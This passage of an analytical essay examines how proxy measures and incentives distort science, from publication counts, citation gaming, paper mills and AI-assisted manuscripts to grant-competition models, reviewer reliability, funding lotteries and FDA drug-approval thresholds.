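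Butler divided scientific journals into quarters by how often other papers cited them, and tracked Australian universities' share of the papers in each. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, that share rose by 28% in the top quarter, 15% in the second and 55% in the third, and doubled in the bottom quarter. Australian hospitals and government laboratories, which the formula did not cover, showed no similar turning point. Her earlier paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), reported that Australia fell from sixth to tenth of eleven countries for citation impact between 1988 and 1993. She concluded that counting papers had raised output and lowered its impact.

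For years this was the standard example of a publication incentive backfiring. Then van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, redid the analysis with a longer run of data. They found that the quantity and quality of Australian research had improved after the policy, and that if the funding had affected quality, it had improved it.

The dates are a problem for Butler's claim. Universities began reporting their publications to the government in 1993 and the formula began to count them in 1995, but the fall to tenth place had happened by 1993. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019) reports her reply that universities knew the change was coming and had already started to respond. This may be true, but it makes her claim harder to test, because nobody can say exactly when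 the policy's effects should begin.

The two sides also measure different things. Butler's figures show Australian universities gaining ground in the best journals, but more slowly than in the worst. If a university publishes everything it would have published anyway and adds some weaker papers, its average quality falls, but science loses only the time spent writing and reading the extra papers. The loss is serious only if the weaker papers replaced better ones, which her figures can't show. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) helps explain the disagreement. It finds that publishing more papers is associated with having a smaller share of them in top-ranked journals, but that measures of citation impact can rise.

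*Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) finds a strong positive correlation between scientists' productivity and the quality of their work. This does not settle the matter either, because able people may do more of everything. The Lucas critique also applies here, as it did to central banks. These scientists chose their own pace, so we cannot infer from the correlation what happens when a funder pays them to speed up.

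Norway later introduced a similar formula but gave more credit for papers in higher-tier journals. *Science of science* (2022) reports a comparison with Australia that found no fall in impact in Norway and attributed this to the weighting. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017), in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, reply that the comparison's own evidence contradicts this conclusion. The Australian case is therefore good evidence that universities respond to a count, but not that their response damaged research.

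### Citations and the h-index

Researchers can inflate their citation counts by citing themselves or agreeing to cite one another, although citation counts seem harder to manipulate than paper counts because citations usually come from other people.

The most popular citation measure for individuals is the *h-index*, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 20, 6, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4. The 50 citations to the most-cited paper count no more than four would. To reach 5, this person needs only one more citation to the fourth paper and two to the fifth, and could supply them by citing their own work in two new papers. Smaldino and McElreath describe a demonstration in which researchers posted six fake papers, which cited the researchers' own work, on a university website. Google Scholar indexed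 the papers, and the researchers' h-indices jumped.

A 2010 reform in Italy required candidates for professorships to qualify through a national procedure that, in the sciences, compared their publications and citations with set thresholds. In *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, Seeber and colleagues (2019) followed 886 Italian scientists and found that self-citation rose sharply after the rule came in, especially among junior and less-cited researchers, who had the most to gain. This pattern is hard to explain by a general change in citing habits, which should have affected full professors too.

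The estimated size of the effect depends on the method. In *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) estimated that the self-citation rate of more than 15,000 Italian professors rose by an average of 9.5%, after allowing for changes in output and co-authorship. In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) found that the share of Italy's citations that came from within Italy rose unusually sharply after the reform, compared with other large research nations. They suspect that groups of colleagues were also trading citations, which a count of self-citations would miss. But national figures cannot show whether colleagues traded citations or cited each other more because they read more of each other's work.

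*The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) compared the citation records of scientists in biology, computer science, economics and physics with the awards they had won, used as a measure of reputation. The correlation between h-index and awards had fallen substantially.

This is rare direct evidence of a proxy becoming less accurate, but gaming may not be the main cause. Koltun and Hafner link the decline to changes in authorship. Some physics papers now have thousands of authors, each of whom receives full credit for every citation. When Koltun and Hafner divided each paper's citations among its authors, the resulting index tracked awards much better. Teams may have grown because experiments became larger, because a place on an author list had become valuable, or both. Only the second would be proxy failure. Awards are themselves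 a proxy, since they reflect what committees admire.

### Paper mills

Where careers depend on papers, some people will buy them. A *paper mill* is a business that produces fabricated or low-quality manuscripts in bulk and sells places on the author list. Its customers include hospital doctors in China, who have often needed publications for promotion but had little time for research. A promotion committee that counts papers can't tell a purchased one from a real one, so the buyer gets the same credit as someone who did the research.

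In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (*PNAS*, 2025), Richardson and colleagues assembled lists of suspected paper-mill products and estimated that their number was doubling every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers doubles about every 15 years. Some of this growth may reflect better detection, since volunteers now search systematically for copied images and text. But better detection would not explain why a group of 45 editors at *PLOS One* had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers and about 30% of those it later retracted. Mills and their brokers seem to have found, or placed, editors who would let their papers through.

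Organised fraud differs from the honest carelessness in Smaldino and McElreath's model, but each can make the other worse. If a field's journals accept thin studies on routine questions, paper mills have an easy template to copy. When a journal tightens its checks, a broker can switch to other journals more easily than an individual cheat could.

### AI-written manuscripts

Language models have made plausible manuscripts much easier to produce. An early sign came from papers using NHANES, a large American health survey whose data are free to download. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) counted the papers that used the survey to link a single factor to a single disease, and found about four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Many of these papers tested one of thousands of possible pairings without correcting for the others.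 When Suchak and colleagues applied a correction to the papers on depression, about half of the associations were no longer statistically significant. They could not show which papers AI had helped to write, but the timing and the repetitive format suggest that it played a part.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) examined about two million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They inferred from traces in the text when each author had started using a language model. After starting, authors posted about a third more papers on one large server and over 50% more on two others. Their output may have been rising anyway, and many of the extra papers may be good, particularly those by people who had struggled to write in English.

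Polished prose also served as a proxy for research quality, though nobody had formally adopted it as one. Before language models, papers in complex, polished prose were more likely to pass peer review, perhaps because authors who took trouble over their writing also took trouble over their research. Among papers that seem to have been written with a language model's help, those in such prose were less likely to pass. Polish had been informative because it took effort, and it stopped being informative once anyone could produce it with almost none.

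Fabricated references are easier to confirm than AI-written text because anyone can look up a reference. In January 2026 GPTZero reported finding about 100 of them in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Those papers were about 1% of the accepted total, and GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells software for detecting AI text. Still, several reviewers had read each paper without noticing the fabricated references. An invented reference shows that the authors did not check their manuscript, though it does not prove that the research is wrong.

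### Attempts to change what counts

Researchers have tried to stop universities from relying on these measures since at least 2012, when editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, known as DORA. More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed it, agreeing not to use journal impact factors to judge individual papers or scientists. But signatories give up nothing by signing, and nobody enforces the agreement.

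*Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations* (McKiernan et al., 2019) examined the promotion rules of 129 North American universities. Of the research-intensive ones, 40% mentioned the impact factor or something close to it, and most of those encouraged its use. The study covers only one point in time, a few years after DORA, so it can't show whether the declaration had changed anything. It does show that using the impact factor was still common, at least on paper. Committees may also follow a measure that their rules never mention.

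The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which grew out of a 2022 European agreement, asks for more. Hundreds of universities, funders and academies have signed the agreement, committing to judge research mainly by peer review, stop using the impact factor and h-index inappropriately, and publish a plan for making these changes. They have five years to complete a first round of changes, so the earliest members must finish in 2027. The action plans show what members intend, but there is still little evidence on whether appointments have changed, let alone whether research has become more reliable. Reading research takes reviewers much longer than counting publications and citations, and tired reviewers may go back to looking at the journal's name.

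In February 2020 two Chinese ministries ordered universities to stop paying bonuses for individual papers and treating the number of indexed papers as a direct measure of merit. Evaluators would instead read a small selection of each researcher's best work, and the science ministry wanted at least a third of it to come from Chinese journals. Officially, the rules removed the most visible high-powered incentive in science.

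China's international output has kept growing since then. Spending and the number of researchers also grew, and papers already under way would have taken years to appear, so the growth does not show that the rules failed. But other pressures to publish remained. In *Research misconduct in China* (2024), Zhang and Wang interviewed academics at three elite Chinese universities, some of whom said that their departments still set publication targets and that they had felt forced to cheat to keep their jobs. The interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that banning a bonus changes little if a university still needs papers for its own ranking and funding, a problem that no university can easily solve alone.

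A fair test of any of these reforms would need an outcome that nobody gains by raising, like the separate exams in Kenya. The number of papers would be a poor measure because a good reform might lower it. Researchers could repeat a random sample of studies from before and after a reform, and compare the results with those from similar institutions that had not changed their rules. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and universities began counting papers to avoid the same delay and expense.

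## Competing for research grants

A funder wants discoveries, but it has to decide which researchers to pay before they make any. So it asks researchers to write proposals and other researchers to score them. The scores stand in for future discoveries, and applicants write whatever they expect reviewers to score highly.

Under this arrangement, applicants spend time on proposals instead of research, and much of that time is wasted even if the scores are perfectly accurate. Researchers whose next grant depends on visible results may also avoid projects that are likely to fail, even when those projects have the highest expected value for science.

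### Why applicants spend so much

Suppose n identical researchers compete for one grant worth V to the winner. Each decides how much work, x, to put into a proposal, and their chance of winning is their share of everyone's work. If the other applicants together put in S, an applicant's expected gain is:

V × x / (x + S) − x

The applicant keeps adding work until another unit raises the expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when VS / (x + S)² = 1. Identical applicants all choose the same x, so S = (n − 1)x, and the equation gives:

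x = V(n − 1) / n²

With two applicants, each spends a quarter of the grant's value, V, competing for it. With ten, each spends 0.09V, for a total of 0.9V.

If all ten applicants did half as much work, each would still win one time in ten, and all would be better off. But an applicant who cut back alone would be less likely to win. And if nine cut back, the tenth would do best by spending about 0.23V, which would raise their chance of winning to 36%.

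In this simple contest the work achieves nothing, because the applicants are identical and the funder could have chosen one at random. Real applicants have better and worse ideas, and competition helps a funder to tell them apart. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) add these differences to the model in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. The researchers in their model know how good their own ideas are, and find it easier to write a strong proposal about a good idea than about a poor one.

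If reviewers could rank these proposals perfectly, the researcher with the weakest winning idea would have to put as much work into a proposal as the grant was worth, because otherwise someone with a slightly weaker idea would write a stronger one. Everyone with a better idea would match that proposal with less work. When a funder funds fewer projects, the weakest winning idea is better, so all the winners have to write stronger proposals.

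The table shows what this implies for one of Gross and Bergstrom's examples, where ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1 and good ones are rare. They chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. In the last column, winning a grant also brings the researcher prestige or promotion worth 0.25, which does nothing for science.

| Share of researchers funded | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to proposals, per grant | Net gain per grant | Net gain if winning also brings prestige |
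|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

Stricter selection finds better projects, but the work of writing proposals grows faster than the benefit. When prestige is at stake, the competition can prevent more research than it funds.

Writing a proposal can also help researchers to sharpen their ideas, and Gross and Bergstrom assume that this benefit offsets a third of the effort. Their formulas imply that the waste stays the same, because applicants put more work into proposals when writing them is partly useful. In the contest with ten identical researchers, they would put in effort worth 1.35V in total and recover 0.45V, so they would still lose 0.9V.

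Inaccurate reviewers can reduce wasted effort. If reviewers can't tell the best proposals apart, researchers gain little by polishing a proposal that is already good.

### How much time goes into proposals

Gross and Bergstrom cite a large survey in which academics at leading American universities spent 8% of their working time on grant proposals, or 19% of their research time. Herbert and colleagues (2013) estimated that Australian researchers spent 550 working years preparing proposals for one national round of health research funding in 2012. About four in five of those proposals failed.

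Nobody has measured how much of this time was wasted, and the figures rely on researchers' own estimates. We can't tell from these figures whether real applicants use up close to nine-tenths of a grant's value.

Two attempts to reduce the burden on applicants fit the contest model better. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application form, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals. In 2012 two divisions of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) replaced two rounds a year with a single two-stage round, partly to save applicants work. The total workload hardly changed, and the NSF later dropped the two-stage system. In the model, applicants decide how much effort to make based on the prize and their rivals, so a shorter form leads them to put more work into each page. But these are only two cases, and neither had a comparison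 group.

### Why rewarding results discourages risk

A funder could avoid some of this waste by rewarding finished research instead of proposals. Gross and Bergstrom suggest this, but warn that it invites Goodhart's law. In a later paper, *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), they find that rewarding results encourages researchers to work hard, but also to choose safe projects.

Other scientists can see what a researcher publishes, but not how hard the researcher worked or how risky the project was. A researcher who publishes nothing for three years may have taken a sensible risk that failed, or may have done very little. If failure were rewarded as much as success, researchers would have no material reason to work, but rewarding only success also penalizes those who worked hard and were unlucky.

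In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a researcher chooses an effort e and a risk r, each between 0 and 1. The project produces something publishable with probability e(1 − r), and publishable results have an average value of r. The expected value is therefore er(1 − r). It reaches its maximum of 0.25 with full effort and a risk of one half, when half of all projects fail.

Suppose that researchers' pay equals the value of what they publish. A researcher who cared only about average pay would choose a risk of one half. But most people prefer a steady income to a gamble with the same average. Gross and Bergstrom represent this preference by making satisfaction rise with the square root of pay, so that four times the pay is only twice as satisfying. The researcher then maximizes (1 − r)√r by choosing a risk r of one third. Fewer projects fail, but the average value drops to 0.22.

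Rewarding researchers in proportion to the square of a result's value would bring the risk back to one half. A result twice as good would earn four times as much. But half the researchers would earn nothing and a few would earn a great deal, and most researchers would dislike that. Scientists largely set their own rewards through hiring, prizes and promotion, so Gross and Bergstrom expect them to choose less unequal rewards. In the example, the rewards that researchers like best produce about a fifth less science than the most productive rewards would.

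The difficulty comes more from hidden effort than from hidden risk. If scientists could see how hard their colleagues worked, they could pay everyone who worked hard the same amount regardless of the result, and nobody would have a reason to avoid risk.

Gross and Bergstrom prove their result only for the case where effort affects whether a project succeeds but not how valuable the success is. They find the same pattern in a second example where effort affects both, but can't rule out exceptions. They also assume that each researcher has only one project. The head of a large laboratory can combine one risky project with several safe ones, so the model probably fits a young scientist on a short contract better.

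Funders often add to the pressure by asking applicants what their last grant produced, even in programmes meant for risky research. Reviewers may also be cautious because, like regulators, they can expect more blame for approving something that fails than for rejecting something that would have succeeded.

### Howard Hughes investigators

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, with scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The Institute funds people more than projects. It gives its investigators great freedom to experiment, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. The NIH reviews its grants at shorter intervals, expects researchers to deliver what they promised, and is less forgiving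 when they apply for renewal.

The Hughes investigators were not chosen at random, so the researchers compared 73 of them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. To make the comparison fair, they gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the Hughes investigators. They then measured how each group's output changed after the Hughes appointments.

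The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also moved into newer lines of research. However, they published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment.

The rise in hits is what we would expect if these scientists had taken more risks. The rise in flops is weaker evidence, because the proportion of papers that flopped barely changed. But a project that fails completely may produce no paper, so citation records would miss it.

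The comparison also can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. Hughes investigators get generous funding and a prestigious title, which may attract better students and more citations. The institute also tries to appoint people who are about to do their best work, and its committees may notice promise that a publication record doesn't show. Azoulay and colleagues' results fit the theory that researchers take more risks when failure does them less harm, but extra money and good selection could explain some of the difference.

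### Whether scores predict success

If reviewers' scores were poor predictors of which projects would succeed, the effort of competing for grants would be even harder to justify. Two economists tested how well the scores predict success, using 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH ranks each application by percentile, and lower is better. The economists looked only at funded applications, to avoid confusing the quality of a proposal with the benefit of receiving money.

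Better scores predicted better results. Among applicants with similar records, in the same field and year, a score about ten points worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, and 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. Reviewers therefore seem to have been especially good at spotting the most influential work. This is evidence against the complaint that panels reward only safe projects, though it provides no information about the applications they rejected.

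Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were drawn from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the grant with the better score would identify the more-cited one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

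Both analyses can be right. Citations vary widely between grants, with a median of 116 and an average of 291 in the full data, so a score can be useful on average but a poor guide to any single grant. Looking only at top scorers also weakens any correlation, as it did for the foundation that checked its scores using only the researchers it had funded.

Suppose a funder can afford half of the projects in this top group. Choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half would improve the average score by about five points. The economists' estimate implies that this would yield about 8% more citations per grant. Fang and colleagues found a difference of 9.6 citations per point, which implies a gain of about 16%. But they did not adjust for the year of the award, and they acknowledge that recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. The true gain is probably nearer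 8%, which is worthwhile if it outweighs the burden of the extra competition.

Citations are themselves a proxy for discoveries. If reviewers and other scientists like the same fashionable topics, review scores will predict citations even if neither has much to do with the value of the research.

### Whether reviewers agree

A score can't be very accurate if it depends mainly on who gives it. Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 proposals for cancer research in panels modelled on the NIH's. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same proposal were no closer than their scores for different proposals. However, the NIH had funded all 25 proposals, some after revision, so they were probably all good. Reviewers who couldn't rank them might still have been able to pick out a bad one.

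Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied a much wider range of proposals, using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability on a scale from 0, where scores are unrelated to the application, to 1, where they depend only on the application. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across the funders, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good.

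Adding reviewers helps, but slowly. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of r, the average of m reviewers' scores has a reliability of:

mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Hesselberg and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.26 for a single reviewer at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging three reviewers' scores would raise it to 0.51, and reaching 0.75 would take nine reviewers. Replacing unusually harsh or generous reviewers wouldn't help much, since consistent differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the disagreement in Norway.

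Some evidence is more encouraging. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found generally high agreement among reviewers for a European fellowship and training programme. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* examined 50,727 later proposals to the same programme, each scored out of 100 by three reviewers. For 25% of the proposals, all three scores were within ten points of one another, and for 12%, no two scores were that close.

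The proposals with close agreement also had the highest average scores, 85 compared with 70 for those with none. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund weaker applications 81% to 82% of the time, but agreed about the top-scoring ones only 33% to 35% of the time. Both results can hold because reviewers can give a strong proposal similar scores and still disagree about whether to fund it, if those scores fall on opposite sides of the funding cutoff.

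### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but struggle to rank strong ones, a funder could ask reviewers only to remove the weak ones, then choose among the rest at random. Fang and colleagues suggest holding the draw among the top 20% of applications. Funders call this a *partial lottery*.

The contest model provides a separate argument for lotteries, which holds even if reviewers rank proposals perfectly. In the example above, a funder that can pay for 15% of researchers gains 0.18 per grant by choosing the best 15%. If it draws lots among the best 45% instead, it gains 0.28. The average project is worse, at 0.66 instead of 0.81, but each qualifying researcher has only a one-in-three chance of being funded and so puts a third as much work into the proposal. Widening the pool matters more than the lottery itself. A lottery among the best 20% would raise the gain only to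 0.20, because researchers would compete almost as hard to get into the pool.

New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation were among the first to use partial lotteries, mostly for exploratory research. In 2019, Gross and Bergstrom knew of no study that compared the efficiency of lotteries with that of ordinary competitions. Saving researchers time is the main benefit their model predicts. A later survey of applicants in New Zealand gave this prediction little support, because most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. However, they may have been used to ordinary competitions, and the model describes what happens once researchers have had time to adjust.

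Funders can also hold the lottery first. If researchers write full proposals only after winning a place in the draw, everyone else is spared the work, whether or not they would have changed their habits. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports that one German funding scheme that drew lots before review had a higher share of women and a lower estimated cost. Other changes in who applied could have contributed to this association. The cost saving is easier to explain, since fewer people write and review proposals. However, the draw excludes excellent ideas as readily as poor ones, before any reviewer has seen them.

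Neither result shows whether lotteries lead to better science. A lottery does make it easier to study what grants achieve, because researchers who win and lose a draw from the same pool should be alike on average, so comparing them years later would give a fair estimate. Testing whether a lottery beats ordinary review would also require comparing programmes that use each method.

### Recent changes at public funders

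Several large funders have changed their rules since the start of 2025. For most applications due on or after 25 January 2025, NIH reviewers give separate scores for the importance of the research and for its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the applicant's expertise and resources, and say only whether these are adequate. The NIH wants reviewers to pay less attention to reputation. That could help unknown researchers, but it might make scores less accurate, because a past record can contain useful information.

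Since 25 September 2025, the NIH has also accepted no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator. In the notice announcing the limit, the agency described a researcher who had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, and said that AI tools might be making this possible. The notice also bars applications that AI has substantially written. The contest model suggests why faster writing might not save much time. As with Australia's shorter form, researchers could use the time they save to strengthen each proposal, and a limit on the number of applications would not prevent this.

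The number of grants matters more in the model, and competition for them has increased. In 2025 the NIH began paying for more of its grants in full upfront, which left less money for new ones. The National Cancer Institute, the NIH's largest institute, lowered its cutoff for standard grants to the 4th percentile for the rest of that year. If the model is right, applicants will waste more effort for each grant awarded.

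In November 2025 the NIH announced that its institutes would stop using fixed score cutoffs. They now weigh scores along with factors such as the agency's priorities and the applicant's career stage. Researchers therefore have less reason to compete for one more percentile point and more reason to write for the officials who make the final choice. In August 2025 the president had already ordered federal agencies, including the NIH and the NSF, to treat reviewers' recommendations as advice and to have senior political appointees review awards. Researchers may then compete on a different proxy, how well their proposals match an administration's priorities.

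According to press reports, the NSF told its staff in December 2025 that they could decide on a proposal after two reviews instead of the usual three. This saves reviewers' time, but if a single score has a reliability of 0.26, as in Austria, the reliability of the average score falls from 0.51 to 0.41.

UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has tried *distributed peer review*, in which applicants score one another's proposals. This guarantees enough reviewers however many people apply, but it also gives applicants a reason to mark down their rivals. A funder can weaken that incentive by having applicants score proposals from a group they aren't competing against.

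## Decision-makers who do not bear the cost of poor output

A grant reviewer who turns down a project that would have succeeded loses nothing. Officials who decide on new medicines may be in a similar position, but their mistakes can kill people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before companies can sell it. Its officials will never take most of the drugs they judge, so a wrong decision may hurt them much more, or much less, than it hurts patients.

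### The approval threshold

Suppose the evidence gives a drug a probability p of being good, meaning that it does patients more good than harm. Approving a bad drug costs A, and refusing a good one costs R. An official who approves the drug faces an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and one who refuses it faces an expected cost of pR. Approval is the better choice when (1 − p)A is less than pR, which rearranges to:

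p > A / (A + R)

If wrongly approving a drug does as much harm as wrongly refusing one, the official should approve any drug with a better than even chance of being good. An official who gets nine times as much blame for a wrong approval as for a wrong refusal will want a 90% chance.

If 1,000 drugs have probabilities of working spread evenly between 0 and 1, an official who approves those above 0.5 lets through about 125 bad drugs and keeps out about 125 good ones. A threshold of 0.9 lets through about 5 bad drugs but keeps out about 405 good ones. If patients lose equally from either mistake, the stricter official harms them more, with 410 mistakes instead of 250. Almost none of those 410 will be traced to a named patient, because nearly all of them are good drugs that patients never received.

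A high threshold isn't proof of bad incentives. If a drug treats a mild rash and might damage the liver, a wrong approval could easily be nine times as harmful to patients as a wrong rejection. The incentive explanation is only that officials weigh A against R differently than the people who need the drug do.

The FDA's incentives may make it too reluctant to approve drugs. Its reviewers examine a company's trials and a senior official makes the decision, when they can see only the evidence about the drug. Doctors can later report the people an approved drug has injured, but nobody can identify the people a refused drug would have saved.

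Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt, who said Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals that the agency had stopped counting. Schmidt could not find one hearing in the agency's whole history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. When Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market before its role in birth defects became known, President Kennedy gave her a medal. She deserved it, but it is hard to think of an official who became famous for approving a useful drug a year early. We would therefore expect officials to be too cautious about approving drugs.

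But Schmidt was defending his agency, and Seidman also reports the opposite view. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told senators that the drug industry put a thousand times more pressure on the FDA than consumer groups did. Companies seeking approval are in constant contact with the agency. The FDA therefore has incentives in both directions, and only evidence about its decisions can show which are stronger.

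### What the 1962 drug law cost

After thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decisions. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that drug companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

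The fall could have had other causes, so Peltzman used the size of the drug market and spending on doctors to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. His model fitted the years before 1962 well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards. He therefore attributed the whole fall to the law.

Losing those drugs would have done no harm if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, doctors would have given up the bad drugs as they gained experience. But new drugs from 1960–62 held an average of 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after their introduction. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing good drugs than they had saved by avoiding bad ones, and estimated the net cost as equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

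Peltzman also checked expert opinion. In its reviews, the American Medical Association cast doubt on 16 of 80 new drugs from just before the law and 9 of 94 from after it. Peltzman estimated that doubtful drugs wasted about the same share of the total benefit in both periods, and argued that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done as well as the law. His own counts are less clear-cut, because the share of doubtful drugs halved, and a difference that large would have had only about a 7% chance of occurring if the law had no effect.

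At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's model already allowed for that. The FDA also said that the number of really important new drugs had stayed steady. Peltzman later replied that the FDA's criteria were subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change.

Peltzman's estimate of what patients lost depends on doctors' choices. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, raised a more serious objection by questioning whether those choices are evidence of a drug's worth. Doctors neither pay for drugs nor take them, and as Seidman notes, they learn little from experience without large controlled trials. If an illness usually clears up by itself, a useless drug for it could keep its market share for years. Peltzman's article also leaves out drug safety, which he discussed in a longer study.

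The pharmacologist William Wardell avoided the problem of doctors' choices by comparing the drugs on sale in Britain and the United States. He judged that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more conservative. Still, one drug in this debate was practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States. It was later found to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

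This is little evidence about the officials' incentives. Congress had ordered the FDA to demand more evidence, so companies would have faced higher costs even if every official had weighed A and R as patients do. Seidman does describe one case where the strictness came from inside the agency. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told him that one person with the power to block them distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs. That sounds more like conviction than fear of blame. Managers began to remove the bottlenecks once they recognised the delay, and by 1974 Wardell was telling senators that the FDA had improved markedly.

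### Too strict for some diseases and too lax for others

Regulators usually design a trial so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The threshold above applies instead to the chance that a drug is good, given its trial results. The best choice of either the error rate or the threshold depends on how A compares with R.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the error rate that would harm patients least. For pancreatic cancer it was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual rate. The usual rate was too lax for prostate cancer, where the calculated rate was 1.2% to 1.5%.

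An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), covers 25 leading causes of death. The best rate was above 2.5% for 20 of them and below it for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. They used national statistics on death and disability to measure harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Taking a drug that has side effects and no benefit counts as a harm of 0.07, whatever the disease. Missing an effective drug counts as the harm of the disease itself, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

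With these values, the approval threshold is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%, for pancreatic cancer, and about 58% for prostate cancer. The threshold is higher in a conventional trial with a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug and a 90% chance of passing an effective one. If the drug had an even chance of working before the trial, as Montazerhodjat and Lo assume, their formulas imply that it passes only if the results raise that chance to about 75%. An official would choose this threshold if a wrong approval did three times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

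The 9% threshold for pancreatic cancer is probably too low. It is based on a drug that removes the whole burden of the disease, and most cancer drugs do much less. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden, R would be about 0.07 and the threshold would rise to 50%.

The general pattern is more believable than the exact numbers. Severe diseases with no good treatment justify more risk than milder ones, so an agency that applied one error rate to all of them would be too strict in some cases and too lax in others, even if its officials had no fear of blame.

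### Reputation and the value of waiting

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, explains delays in drug approval by the FDA's concern for its reputation. In his model, the FDA wants people to trust it to keep them safe, and it believes it can't take back an approval without damaging that trust. It may therefore wait for more evidence even when a drug already looks worth approving.

Suppose a drug has a 70% chance of being good, A and R are both 100, and one more year of trials would show whether the drug is good. Approving it permanently now has an expected loss of 30. Waiting a year causes patients a loss of 10 if the drug is good, so the expected loss is 7. Waiting is therefore better than permanent approval, even though 70% is well above the 50% threshold. But if a year of taking a bad drug also causes patients a loss of 10, and the agency could approve the drug now and withdraw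 it later without embarrassment, the expected loss would be only 3. An agency that hates to reverse itself will wait even when provisional approval would be better for patients.

The model also predicts quicker approvals for companies that submit many drugs, even if their safety records are worse than average, because the agency knows what to expect from them. It predicts that the first drugs for a disease will be approved faster than later ones if patients are well organised and make delay politically damaging. Carpenter shows that large companies can receive favourable treatment without *capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Economists have often taken such treatment as evidence of capture.

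Carpenter developed the idea in a long history of the agency. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* (2010), an agency protecting its reputation will sometimes be too strict and sometimes too loose. This competes with the claim that officials simply fear approving bad drugs, but the threshold reasoning still applies. When angry patients are watching, refusing a drug also brings blame, so R rises and the threshold falls. A theory that allows both mistakes is harder to refute, unless somebody specifies beforehand whose opinion will matter most to the agency. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, expresses doubt that it shows what motivates regulators.

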